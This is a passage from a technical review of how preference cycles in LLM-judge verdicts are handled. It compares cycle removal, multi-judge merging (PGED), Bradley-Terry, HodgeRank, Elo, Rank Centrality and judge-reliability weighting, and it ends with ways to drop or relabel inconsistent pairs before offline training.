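If errors are independent and the judge's accuracy is p, each verdict in a circular triad is false with probability (2 − p)/3, or about 37% at 90% accuracy. Deleting one at random therefore removes a correct verdict more often than a false one. It also ranks one response first and another last by chance, whereas win rates would give all three equal rewards.

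The same thing happens in larger groups when the judge reverses two responses that are two places apart. Suppose the only error among five responses is D over B, which creates the circular triad B → C → D → B. A beats all three and E loses to all three, so their comparisons don't show which verdict in the triad is wrong. If the reversed responses are three or more places apart, the error creates at least two circular triads that share only the false verdict, so the only minimum set is that verdict alone.

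The table shows the number of pairs of each kind. The last column gives the share of deletions that would remove the false verdict if the judge made one error, all errors that create a cycle were equally likely, and exact search chose at random among the smallest sets.

| Responses | Neighbors: no cycle | Two places apart: cycle, but no hint | Three or more apart: unique deletion | Deletions that hit the false verdict |
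|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 pairs | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 67% |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 15 | 81% |
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 45 | 88% |

With four responses and one wrong verdict, the graph shows which verdict is wrong only if that verdict reverses the best and worst responses, the pair a judge is least likely to get wrong. Judges contradict themselves mostly on close pairs, so the real hit rates are probably lower than those in the table.

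### Do false verdicts lie in more cycles?

Liu and colleagues argue that false verdicts stand out because they lie in more cycles than correct ones. If the judge gives a false verdict on two responses that are d places apart in the true order, each of the d − 1 responses between them closes a circular triad if the judge compared it correctly with both, which has probability p². If the verdict is correct, a response between them closes a triad only if the judge got both comparisons wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². A response ranked above or below both closes a triad with probability p(1 − p) in either case.

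Among n responses, the expected numbers of circular triads are therefore

false verdict: (d − 1)p² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)

correct verdict: (d − 1)(1 − p)² + (n − 1 − d)p(1 − p)

Liu and colleagues simplify this by comparing a false verdict that spans nearly the whole ranking with an upper bound for correct verdicts, (n − 2)p(1 − p). The ratio of the first to the second is about p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 at 60% accuracy, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%.

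They also state that the inequality holds for every distance d above zero, but it fails for neighbors. On average, a false verdict lies in (d − 1)(2p − 1) more circular triads than a correct one, and this difference is zero when d is 1. With eight responses and 90% accuracy, a false verdict between the best and the worst lies in 4.9 circular triads on average. A false verdict between neighbors lies in 0.54, the same as a correct one.

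The argument assumes that a true ranking exists, that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, and that p exceeds one half. Liu and colleagues state most of these assumptions. They recommend at least four responses and preferably eight. They define p as the chance that a verdict is free of random error, rather than the chance that it is right. A judge that always prefers longer responses could therefore have a p of 100%, and removing cycles would recover its ranking by length.

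Simulations tested the argument using judges with 70% to 90% accuracy and groups of 8 to 12 responses. Each of the 25 combinations of accuracy and group size had 1,000 trials, and the greedy heuristic chose which verdicts to delete. On average, 85.2% of the deleted verdicts were errors, while a random verdict from the graph would have been an error 20.1% of the time. The share of deleted verdicts that were errors rose from 76.3% with eight responses to 91.6% with twelve.

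The 20.1% baseline overstates the heuristic's advantage because it comes from picking verdicts at random from the whole graph. Every circular triad contains at least one error, so deleting a random verdict from one is already more likely to remove an error. By the formula above, it would do so about 40% of the time at the simulated accuracies. The heuristic's rate is roughly double that and four times the baseline.

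The simulation's group sizes also favor the method. Liu and colleagues' training experiments use at most eight responses, and their test of different group sizes uses four to seven, so the smallest simulated groups are about as large as the largest groups in most of the training. The same appendix also gives a lower hit rate of 50–70% for accuracies of 70–80%, without stating the group size. That rate is close to what the table above suggests for four or five responses.

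### Using the strength of each verdict

A judge's confidence can settle cases that the arrows alone leave open. Braverman and Mossel show how to include it. If a verdict is correct with probability p, its arrow should have the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

and the most likely ranking is the one whose backward arrows have the least total weight. Suppose a judge picks A over B with 95% confidence, B over C with 90% and C over A with 60%. If those figures are accurate, the weights are 2.94, 2.20 and 0.41, so the developer should delete C over A. Without weights, the choice would have been random. Liu and colleagues mention weighting by confidence only as a possible extension.

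Weights estimated from a few verdicts are noisy, so the ranking that contradicts the least weight partly fits the noise. *Close and Sort* (2026) tested this on 5,120 simulated sets of preferences among 14 items. It compared the exact best ranking for the observed log-odds with the ranking from a method that first smooths them. The smoothing describes each item with two numbers, which is enough to represent some cycles. The smoothed version was closer to the best possible ranking in 68.6% of cases with four observations per pair, and in 85.7% with 64. The simulated preferences had the same two-number structure that the method assumes, which favors it, but the result still shows that the ranking with the least contradicted weight is not always the best estimate.

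### Merging several judges

Another way to obtain weights is to ask several judges. Hu and colleagues proposed this in 2024 under the name GED, for preference graph ensemble and denoising. They renamed it PGED in the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. The method has three steps:

1. Merge the judges' graphs by adding up the weights of their arrows. If two judges prefer A to B and one prefers B to A, the merged graph has an arrow of weight 2 from A to B and one of weight 1 back.
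2. Delete backward arrows with a weighted version of the greedy heuristic, which compares the total weight of a response's wins with that of its losses.
3. Rank each response by the number of others that can be reached from it by following arrows, and break ties alphabetically.

In the five-response example, deleting the verdict that E beats B gives counts of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the last step, which match the true ranking. In the original graph, A reaches four responses, but B, C, D and E reach three each because they are in the same cycle. The count can't rank responses within a cycle, so the method depends on the deletion step to separate them.

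Cycles may still need to be broken after the judges' verdicts are merged. In *Close and Sort*, the graphs of majority verdicts from AI judges contained a circular triad in 34.69% of 3,600 cases. Majority verdicts can form a cycle even when no single judge's verdicts do. If three judges rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

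Merging the judges' graphs before cleaning them worked better than the reverse in a test where judges ranked 30 language models. Hu and colleagues found an average rank correlation with the reference ranking of 72.5, on a scale up to 100, when they merged first, and 67.3 when they cleaned each judge's graph first and then combined the resulting rankings. Cleaning first discards a judge's minority verdicts before the other judges can confirm them.

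Real cycles can sometimes be broken in more than one way with the same number of deletions. In one of the paper's examples, ten responses to a programming problem, the listed cycles are 9 → 4 → 3 → 9, 9 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 9 and 9 → 4 → 3 → 7 → 9. The method breaks all three by deleting the verdict for 4 over 3, but deleting the verdict for 9 over 4 would also have broken them.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

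Hu and colleagues prove that with enough judges, the method recovers the true preferences. They assume a true acyclic graph and N judges who each see a randomly distorted copy. Each judge reverses a true arrow with probability ½ − ε. If two responses have no true order, each judge adds an arrow in a random direction with probability δ₂. All of this happens independently. The probability that the cleaned graph contains every true arrow is then at least

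1 − 2a × exp(−Nε²/2) − 2u × exp(−Nε² / (6u²δ₂ + 2uε))

where a is the number of true arrows and u the number of pairs without a true order. When the true order is complete, u is zero and the last term disappears.

The bound is only useful with far more judges than anyone uses. For five responses and judges that are right 80% of the time, a is 10 and ε is 0.3. The guaranteed chance of success then rises above zero only at 67 judges and reaches 95% at 134. With the three judges and ten responses in Hu and colleagues' main experiments, the bound gives no guarantee. The true chance of success can be much higher than the bound, but it can't be calculated from the theorem.

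The proof also relies more on voting than on breaking cycles. Its main step shows that, with enough judges, the majority is right on every pair that has a true order. If that order is complete, the majority verdicts have no cycle, and the cleaning step only deletes the minority verdicts. The theorem therefore gives no evidence that breaking cycles corrects a mistaken majority.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy because language models learn from overlapping data and often have the same biases. If every judge prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, adding judges will only make the wrong verdict look more certain.

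### Results for choosing responses

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten responses to each question from five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, instruction following and assistant tasks. Judges compared the responses, and the researchers scored the top-ranked one. The table gives average scores across the five benchmarks. Choosing a response at random scored 51.29.

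| Judge | Without cycle removal | With cycle removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three small judges merged | 54.87 | 56.98 (56.05 in the preprint) |

Cycle removal raised the average for every judge, and the three small judges together did better than the much larger Qwen2-72B. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycle removal also did better than the 53.6 to 53.9 reached by methods that fit a score to each response.

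HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, accounts for about four fifths of Qwen2-72B's average improvement. The model's score on it rose from 60.97 to 68.90, a gain of about 13 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the gains were between 0.12 and 0.98 points.

The preprint reports a score of 56.05 for the merged judges with cycle removal. The published version reports 56.98, with higher scores on all five benchmarks. The scores without cycle removal and those of the single judges are the same in both versions, so the benefit of removing cycles from the merged graph grew from 1.18 points to 2.11. That increase is nearly as large as the original benefit, which is a reason to treat the benefit's exact size with caution.

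It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting errors. If the researchers ranked the uncleaned graphs by the same count of reachable responses, all the responses in a cycle would have tied and been ordered alphabetically. Any sensible way of breaking those ties would then have improved the scores. Comparing cycle removal with a plain count of wins would distinguish the effect of correcting errors from that of breaking ties.

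Stronger judges helped more than extra ones. In the preprint, the average was 55.10 with two small judges, 56.05 with three and 56.39 with four, but reached 60.89 when Hu and colleagues used three larger models. Weighting the three small judges by accuracy raised the average only to 56.23, because the weights were nearly equal (0.326, 0.352 and 0.322).

The method needs many judge calls, 270 per question when three judges compare ten responses in both orders. Hu and colleagues reduced the number with a version that compares random pairs first and then the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. It scored 54.91 with half of the comparisons and 54.00 with 30%.

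### Results for instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues also used the method to choose training data. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had Qwen1.5-14B write eight responses to each. The three small judges picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the chosen responses. For comparison, they trained on random responses, on the longest responses, and on those chosen by ContraSolver, another method that searches for contradictions in a preference graph.

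A reward model then scored the trained models on HH-RLHF, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.07 | 62.37 |
| Random response | 66.14 | 61.30 |
| Longest response | 66.65 | 62.52 |
| ContraSolver | 66.66 | 62.35 |
| GED | 67.17 | 63.00 |

The Mistral-7B figures for ContraSolver and GED are averages of the four subset scores in the preprint. The preprint's average column lists 62.85 and 63.50, which do not match those scores. With the corrected figures, GED beats choosing the longest response by about half a point for both models.

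The published version reports larger differences for Llama-2-7B on other tests. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on PGED's choices won 53.5% of comparisons with the original model, while the model trained on the longest responses won 50.0%. On three other sets of instructions, the PGED-trained model led the model trained on the longest responses by 1.6 to 1.9 points.

None of these training runs used the merged graph without cycle removal, so the experiments do not show whether deleting verdicts helped. The better results may come from having three judges choose the data.

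## Fitting one ranking with Bradley-Terry, Elo and related methods

A developer can keep all the verdicts instead of deleting some, and fit a score to each response. The fit treats any verdict that contradicts the ranking as a chance result. Liu and colleagues list the Bradley-Terry model, Rank Centrality and HodgeRank among the classical methods of this kind. They also list Kemeny's ranking, which cycle removal approximates. Statisticians developed these methods to rank a fixed set of items once. RLAIF differs in an important way, because the judge produces a new small group of verdicts for every prompt.

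### Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood

Let s_i be the Bradley-Terry strength of response i, so that i beats j with probability σ(s_i − s_j). With γ_i = e^(s_i), this probability becomes γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j), which simplifies the calculation. The maximum likelihood strengths are those that make the judge's verdicts most probable. At those strengths, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number, as Butler and Whelan (2000) explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

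Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, describes a simple way to find them, which goes back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929:

1. Start with any positive values of γ.
2. Replace each γ_i by W_i / Σ_j [N_ij / (γ_i + γ_j)], where W_i is the number of wins of response i and N_ij is the number of times the judge compared i with j.
3. Rescale the values so that they sum to 1, and repeat until they stop changing.

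Every round raises the likelihood until it reaches its maximum, if it has one.

In the five-response example, where the judge wrongly picks E over B, we can run this on B, C, D and E. B and C each have two wins within this group, and D and E each have one. If all four start level, B's γ is 2 times D's after one round, 2.55 times after two and 2.80 times after three, and the ratio approaches 3. The fit therefore gives B and C each a 75% chance of beating D and the same chance of beating E, while B against C and D against E are both 50%. B's expected wins are 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2, which matches its actual total. The false verdict, E over B, has a fitted probability of 25%.

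### When no finite fit exists

This calculation leaves out A because A has no finite strength. A won all four of its comparisons, so its expected number of wins must be four, which requires a 100% chance of beating every opponent and therefore an infinite lead in strength.

A finite fit exists only if, however we split the responses into two sets, each set has beaten the other at least once. Lester Ford Jr. found this general condition in 1957, and Hunter gives the reason for it. If one set won every comparison with the rest, doubling γ for the whole set would make those wins more probable and change nothing else. We could keep doubling, so the likelihood would have no maximum. The condition is equivalent to the preference graph being strongly connected. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that strong connection is necessary and sufficient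 for a unique finite fit, once a constraint such as a fixed sum sets the zero point of the scale.

If the graph is not strongly connected, Butler and Whelan show that the strengths are still finite within each strongly connected component, but the fitted chance that a response beats one in a lower component is 100%. Here, A has a fitted 100% chance of beating each of the other four. Deleting E over B makes things worse because the remaining nine verdicts form an acyclic graph, so every response is its own component and all the gaps between strengths become infinite. The ranking is still A, B, C, D, E, but infinite scores cannot be used as rewards.

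An acyclic graph never has a finite Bradley-Terry fit, so finite fits become rarer as judges get better. If we leave out ties, at least 95% of GPT-5.2's four-response groups contain no cycle and so have no finite Bradley-Terry strengths. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that the condition for a finite fit can only be checked once the results are in, so a developer cannot rule out this problem in advance.

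The usual solution is to add a prior or adjust the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) transforms the win counts so that the graph is always strongly connected. A simple version counts each verdict as 0.9 wins for the winner and 0.1 for the loser. If we set B's strength to zero, the ten verdicts in the example then give these strengths:

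| Split of each win | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.87 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.20 | 0 | 0 | −1.06 | −1.06 |

A's lead more than doubles when the split changes, although the verdicts are the same. The size of an undefeated response's lead depends on the developer's choice of prior rather than on the judge's verdicts.

### Why the order matches the win counts

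B and C have equal strengths in every version of the fit because they have equal win counts, and the same is true of D and E. When the judge has compared every pair once, each response has faced all the others, so a stronger response has more expected wins. Since expected wins must equal actual wins, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of the win counts. Butler and Whelan call this a familiar result.

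The model uses only the win counts. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents a 1963 proof based on circular triads. Reversing all three arrows of a circular triad gives each of its responses one new win and takes one away, so the win counts and the likelihood don't change. If we reverse B → C → E → B in the example, B correctly beats E, but C now wrongly beats B, and E wrongly beats C. The new graph has two false verdicts instead of one, on different pairs, yet the Bradley-Terry fit is identical. Unlike Bradley-Terry, a method that looks for the fewest contradictions can use the directions of those arrows.

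### HodgeRank and its cyclic remainder

HodgeRank treats each verdict as a measured difference between two scores. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced it in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. Let Y_ij be +1 if i beats j and −1 if j beats i. HodgeRank picks the scores that minimize

Σ w_ij × (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

where the sum runs over all pairs that the judge has compared and w_ij is the pair's weight, such as its number of comparisons. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. It always has a finite solution, even for an acyclic graph.

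If the judge has compared all pairs once, the solution is

s_i = (wins of i − losses of i) / n

which gives 4/5, 0, 0, −2/5 and −2/5 for A, B, C, D and E. Jiang and colleagues note that this is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The scores are a rescaled and shifted version of the win rates, and GRPO's group-relative advantage removes any such rescaling and shift. Both therefore lead to exactly the same advantages in the example: 1.83, 0, 0, −0.91 and −0.91. A developer who replaces win rates with HodgeRank scores in this setting has changed nothing.

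HodgeRank also computes the remainder, the part of the verdicts that no set of scores can explain. This remainder consists entirely of flows around cycles. Jiang and colleagues propose using its size as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking, since a large remainder means that no single order fits the data well.

The calculation is short for a tournament. Adding up Y around any triad gives +1 or −1 if the triad is transitive and +3 or −3 if it is circular. The sum of the squared remainders is the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by n. With T circular triads, it is therefore

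remainder = (C(n, 3) + 8T) / n

The example has ten triads, two of them circular, so the remainder is 26/5 = 5.2. The squares of all ten verdicts sum to 10, so 52% of the variation is cyclic. A judge without errors would leave 20%, because HodgeRank treats A's win over E as a difference of 1, the same as A's win over B, and no five scores fit such differences exactly. Verdicts decided by coin flips would leave 60% on average.

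The remainder is thus another form of the count of circular triads. Pokharel and colleagues correctly describe Kendall's coefficient of consistence as a summary of it, but they also state that the cyclic part is negligible when the coefficient is near 1, which is false for win-or-lose verdicts. Even a perfectly transitive tournament, whose coefficient is 1, has a cyclic share of (n − 2)/(3n), which rises towards one third as n grows.

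Graded verdicts suit the method better. In the earlier cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A, the judge's confidence gave log-odds of 2.94, 2.20 and 0.41, which sum to 5.55. HodgeRank subtracts a third of this sum, 1.85, from each, leaving fitted differences of 1.09 for A over B, 0.35 for B over C and −1.44 for C over A. The ranking is A, B, C, the same as if the developer had deleted C over A. But the fitted chances that A beats B and that B beats C fall to 75% and 59%, because least squares spreads the contradiction evenly over all three verdicts instead of attributing it all to C over A.

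If some comparisons are missing, the remainder has two parts. The local part comes from circular triads, and the harmonic part comes from longer cycles that can't be broken down into triads because of the missing comparisons. For instance, if the judge has compared only four pairs and its verdicts form the cycle B → C → D → E → B, all of the inconsistency is harmonic. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) interprets the local part as inconsistency among items ranked close together and the harmonic part as inconsistency among items ranked far apart. This interpretation can't be taken literally in a tournament, where every cycle breaks down into triads and the harmonic part is always zero. In the earlier example, all of the remainder is local, although the false verdict is between the second-best response and the worst.

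### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960, updates ratings after every match. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) gives the version that developers use to compare language models. The expected result of i against j is

P_ij = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

and after the match, i's rating changes by K × (result − P_ij), where the result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. The step size K is often 32, so a win over an equal opponent is worth 16 points.

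*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo's expected result is a Bradley-Terry probability on a different scale, and that each Elo update is one step of gradient ascent on the likelihood of a single match. Because each step responds only to the latest match, the ratings rarely settle. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but responses to a prompt do not change between comparisons.

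The table compares two Elo runs in which all five responses start at 1,000 and K is 32. One run processes the ten verdicts in alphabetical order, from A–B to D–E, and the other processes them in reverse.

| Order of verdicts | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 1,060 | 998 | 1,002 | 972 | 969 |
| Reversed | 1,060 | 1,002 | 999 | 969 | 971 |

The first run ranks C above B, and the second ranks E above D. The order in which the system received the verdicts causes both differences. Otherwise, the ratings are close to a count of wins. With a very small K, the expected result stays at ½, and each rating equals the starting value plus K/2 times (wins − losses). A larger K gives more weight to recent matches.

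Training can magnify tiny differences of this kind. Suppose a judge prefers A over B, then B over C, then C over A. Elo rates A at 998.5, B at 1,000.7 and C at 1,000.8. GRPO divides each rating's deviation from the mean by the ratings' tiny standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0.69 and 0.72. Training would then push strongly against A only because its loss came last. With win rates, all three advantages would have been zero.

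There are two ways to deal with Elo's dependence on match order. One is to shuffle the verdicts many times and average the ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), which tests how robust Elo ratings are, reorders a sequence of 1,000 match results up to 10,000 times. The other is to drop the updates and fit all matches at once by maximum likelihood. *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament that tests language models as therapists, does this to avoid the order dependence.

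The remedies perform about equally well. Liu, Li and colleagues compared them on 4,321 human votes between 20 chatbots, measuring accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles scored 0.749, and maximum likelihood scored 0.750.

### Rank Centrality's random walk

In *Rank Centrality* (2012), Negahban, Oh and Shah score items by a random walk from losers to winners. From response i, the walk moves to response j with probability proportional to the share of their comparisons that j won, and otherwise stays at i. A response's score is the long-run share of time the walk spends there. To compute the scores, the developer starts with equal shares and applies the transition probabilities repeatedly until the shares stop changing.

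The walk stops when it reaches an undefeated response. In the example, that response is A, so A scores 1 and the others score 0. In a graph without cycles, the walk always ends at an undefeated response, so the method can't rank the rest. Like Bradley-Terry, it needs a strongly connected graph to give every response a useful score.

For B, C, D and E alone, the scores are 40%, 30%, 10% and 20%. Unlike the methods above, Rank Centrality breaks the ties between responses with equal win counts, because a win over a strong response sends more of the walk to the winner than a win over a weak one. It correctly puts B above C. But it also gives E twice the score of D, because E's only win is the false one over B, the highest-scoring response. In a small group with one verdict per pair, a single upset can raise a response's score a lot.

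Rank Centrality works better with more data. Negahban and colleagues found that its error on simulated Bradley-Terry data was about the same as that of maximum likelihood. They also proved that when n items are compared in random pairs, the number of comparisons only has to grow slightly faster than n log n for the scores to become accurate. For thousands of items, that is far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair would take, but a group of eight has only 28 pairs, so there is little to reduce.

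### When fitting does better than counting

Fitting can improve on win counts when responses have faced different opponents. Suppose the judge has made only four comparisons, all correct: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. B, C and D each win 50% of their comparisons. HodgeRank gives A to E scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, which rank them in the true order. But four comparisons in a chain contain no cycle, so the remainder would be zero even if one of them were wrong.

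Simple counts can still give the right order when comparisons are missing. If we delete E over B from the full example, B and E have only three opponents each. HodgeRank then scores A through E at 0.80, 0.47, 0, −0.40 and −0.87, and their win rates are 100%, 67%, 50%, 25% and 0%, so both methods restore the true order. The advantage of fitting grows as the sets of opponents become more unequal, which is common when human users vote on chatbots but rare when a judge compares every pair in a group.

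Repeated or graded verdicts also help, mainly by keeping the fitted strengths finite. A judge that picks A over B in nine runs out of ten gives B one win, which adds an arrow back to A. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish between "hard" Bradley-Terry, which uses wins and losses, and "soft" Bradley-Terry, which uses the judge's probabilities. They first average the probabilities from the two presentation orders to remove position bias. In soft Bradley-Terry, a 70% preference for A counts as 0.7 wins for A and 0.3 for B. As long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1, every pair has some weight in both directions, so the strengths are finite.

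However, if the judge has compared every pair equally often, soft Bradley-Terry simply ranks the responses by their average probability of winning, for the same reason that the hard version ranks them by number of wins.

### Weighting judges by estimated reliability

A jury of several judges gives the fit something to estimate that counting wins cannot: how far to trust each judge. Qian and colleagues call their method BT-σ. It gives each judge k a number σ_k, which has nothing to do with the logistic function of the same name, and models the judge's probabilities as

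P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

A small σ_k means the judge's probabilities respond sharply to differences in strength, while a large one means they stay near 50% or do not follow the common ranking. The method fits the strengths and all the σ_k together, without human labels. When every judge has compared every pair, it ranks responses by their average probability of winning, with each judge weighted by 1/σ_k.

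In the study, eight open-weight judges with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters compared every pair of summaries in SummEval (100 news articles with 16 summaries each) and every pair of replies in Topical-Chat (60 conversations with six replies each). The table shows the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over four aspects of quality in each dataset.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
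|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry, each judge calibrated on human labels | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| BT-σ | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| BT-σ with wins and losses only | 48.3 | 60.2 |

Qian and colleagues credit the global ranking that Bradley-Terry imposes for the improvement from the first row to the next two. This can't explain the improvement for soft Bradley-Terry, which must give the same ranking as an average of the same probabilities when every pair is present. The correction for position bias is the likelier cause, because they describe it as a step in all the Bradley-Terry methods, while their formula for the plain average uses uncorrected probabilities.

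BT-σ, which adds judge weights to soft Bradley-Terry, scores 1.1 points higher than soft Bradley-Terry on SummEval and 1.3 points higher on Topical-Chat. Most of the SummEval gain comes from coherence, where the correlation rose from 53.9 to 57.4, while the correlation on consistency fell slightly. The significance tests compare the new methods with the plain average, so they do not establish that the weights themselves helped.

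On SummEval, the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 50.4 with soft Bradley-Terry, 0.1 below the weighted jury of eight and above the unweighted one. The method may be most useful to developers without human labels, who would not otherwise know which judge to pick. Across the eight judges, the correlation between 1/σ_k and agreement with human scores was 0.72 on SummEval and 0.67 on Topical-Chat.

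The weights were even more closely related to consistency. The correlation between 1/σ_k and the share of triads without a cycle was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. But the cycle counts seem to include position bias. The reported cycle rate for engagingness on Topical-Chat is 44%, while a tournament of six replies can have at most 8 circular triads out of 20, or 40%. So the count must include pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the replies were swapped. Averaging the two orders pulls such a judge's probabilities towards 50%, which raises its σ_k. Part of the correlation may therefore show only that judges with strong position bias receive less weight.

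*am-ELO* applies the same idea to human voters. Liu, Li and colleagues multiply the difference in ratings by each voter's ability, which can be negative if the voter tends to prefer the weaker chatbot. On the 4,321 votes from 42 people, this raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.758. The method was more effective against sabotage. When the researchers corrupted some voters' records, it identified the affected voters with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 90%.

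As with merged graphs, neither method can correct an error that most judges share, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. BT-σ also needs the judges' token probabilities, which they say limits it to open-weight models.

### Relabelling pairs with the fitted scores

Once every response has a score, the developer can replace the judge's verdicts with labels that agree with the scores. A hard label marks the higher-scoring response as the winner. A soft label gives the fitted probability that response i beats response j, σ(s_i − s_j). In the example, Bradley-Terry without a prior changes the ten verdicts as follows.

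| Pairs | Judge's verdict | Soft label |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C, D and E | A wins (correct) | 100% for A |
| B–D, C–D, C–E | first response wins (correct) | 75% for the first |
| B–E | E wins (false) | 75% for B |
| B–C, D–E | first response wins (correct) | 50% |

The fit reverses the false verdict, but it also erases two correct ones. Exact cycle removal would have deleted the false verdict and kept the other nine.

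Hard labels are risky when the scores are close. In the alphabetical Elo run, C is less than four points ahead of B, which gives C a 50.5% chance of beating B. A hard label would record a full win for C in that run and a full win for B in the reversed run. The soft label would be close to 50% in both.

The training loss magnifies the difference. For a soft label q, the loss on a pair whose rewards differ by d is

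−q × log σ(d) − (1 − q) × log σ(−d)

which is lowest at d = log(q/(1 − q)). A label of 75% leads the reward model to a difference of 1.10, and a label of 50.5% to a difference of 0.02. A hard label has no such minimum, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart however close the scores were.

Fitted gaps are also much less certain than they look. Bradley-Terry puts B ahead of E by 1.10, but the usual large-sample formula gives this gap a standard error of about 1.6. Although the formula is only rough for six verdicts, one verdict per pair is clearly too little data to establish a gap of that size, and even the 75% label may be too confident.

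The alternative is to record small gaps as ties. Hunter describes two extensions of Bradley-Terry that include them. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a judge estimates the difference in strength with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold. In Davidson's 1970 model, the probability of a tie is highest when two strengths are equal and falls as they move apart. The developer can use either model to estimate, from the judge's own ties, how large a gap the judge needs to pick a winner, and then apply the same standard when relabelling. Setting the threshold too high removes correct verdicts as well as false ones. In the example, any value above 1.10 would turn all six pairs among B, C, D and E into ties, which would remove the false verdict along with five correct ones.

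## Discarding or relabelling pairs before offline training

In offline training, the developer collects all the verdicts before training on the stored pairs. The developer may train a new judge to imitate an older one, fit a reward model, or apply DPO to the policy. In each case, when a cycle makes a verdict suspect, the developer must decide whether to drop the pair, reverse the verdict, record a tie, or keep the verdict at a lower weight.

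### What each treatment does to the loss

In the five-response example, the false verdict is E over B. Let d be B's lead over E in reward, r(B) − r(E). For each treatment, the table shows minus the slope of the loss with respect to d. A negative value means the treatment shrinks B's lead, and a larger magnitude means a stronger effect. The last column assumes that other pairs have already given B a lead of 2.

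| Treatment | Loss | Push at d = 0 | Push at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep E over B | −log σ(−d) | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Keep it at half weight | −½ log σ(−d) | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Record a tie | −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d) | 0 | −0.38 |
| Drop the pair | none | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse to B over E | −log σ(d) | +0.50 | +0.12 |

Relabelling a pair as a tie has the same effect as dropping it only while the two responses have equal rewards. Once B's reward is higher, the tie pulls the rewards together almost as strongly as the false verdict would at half weight. That is right for equally good responses but harmful for B and E, which are three places apart in the ranking.

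A lower weight slows the push in the wrong direction without stopping it. A soft label of 75% for E gives the same initial push as half weight, −0.25, but the push ends once E leads by 1.10.

Reversing a verdict makes sense if the verdict is more likely to be false than true. This is the case for the verdict E over B if the judge is 80% or 90% accurate. But each verdict in a lone circular triad is more likely to be true than false if the judge is better than chance, so the developer should not reverse one without further evidence.

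*Voting with the Graph* recommends dropping verdicts rather than reversing them, but reversal did better in its simulations of large groups. With 8 to 12 responses, reversing the deleted verdicts would have made 85.2% of them correct, whereas 79.9% of the judge's original verdicts were correct. Dropping is safer with three or four responses, because a single error often leaves no indication of which verdict is wrong.

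### Dropping verdicts that disagree with the win counts

Yu and colleagues clean the verdicts that a strong judge, the teacher, supplies for training a weaker one, the student. Their filter, ELSPR, works on one prompt at a time:

1. The teacher compares every pair of responses in both orders. If the two orders disagree, the pair gets an arrow each way, like a tie.
2. The filter finds the strongly connected components. Verdicts between different components are in no cycle, so they stay.
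3. Within each component, the filter ranks the responses by win count and places responses with equal counts level.
4. It keeps the original verdicts that agree with this ranking and discards the rest, including any win between two responses that are now level.

In the example, A is a component of its own, so the filter keeps its four wins. In the other component, B and C have two wins each, and D and E have one each. The new ranking therefore places B and C in a tie above D and E, which are also tied. The filter keeps B over D, C over D and C over E, which agree with this ranking. It discards E over B, which contradicts the ranking, and B over C and D over E, because the ranking ties those pairs. In total it removes three of the ten verdicts, two of which were correct.

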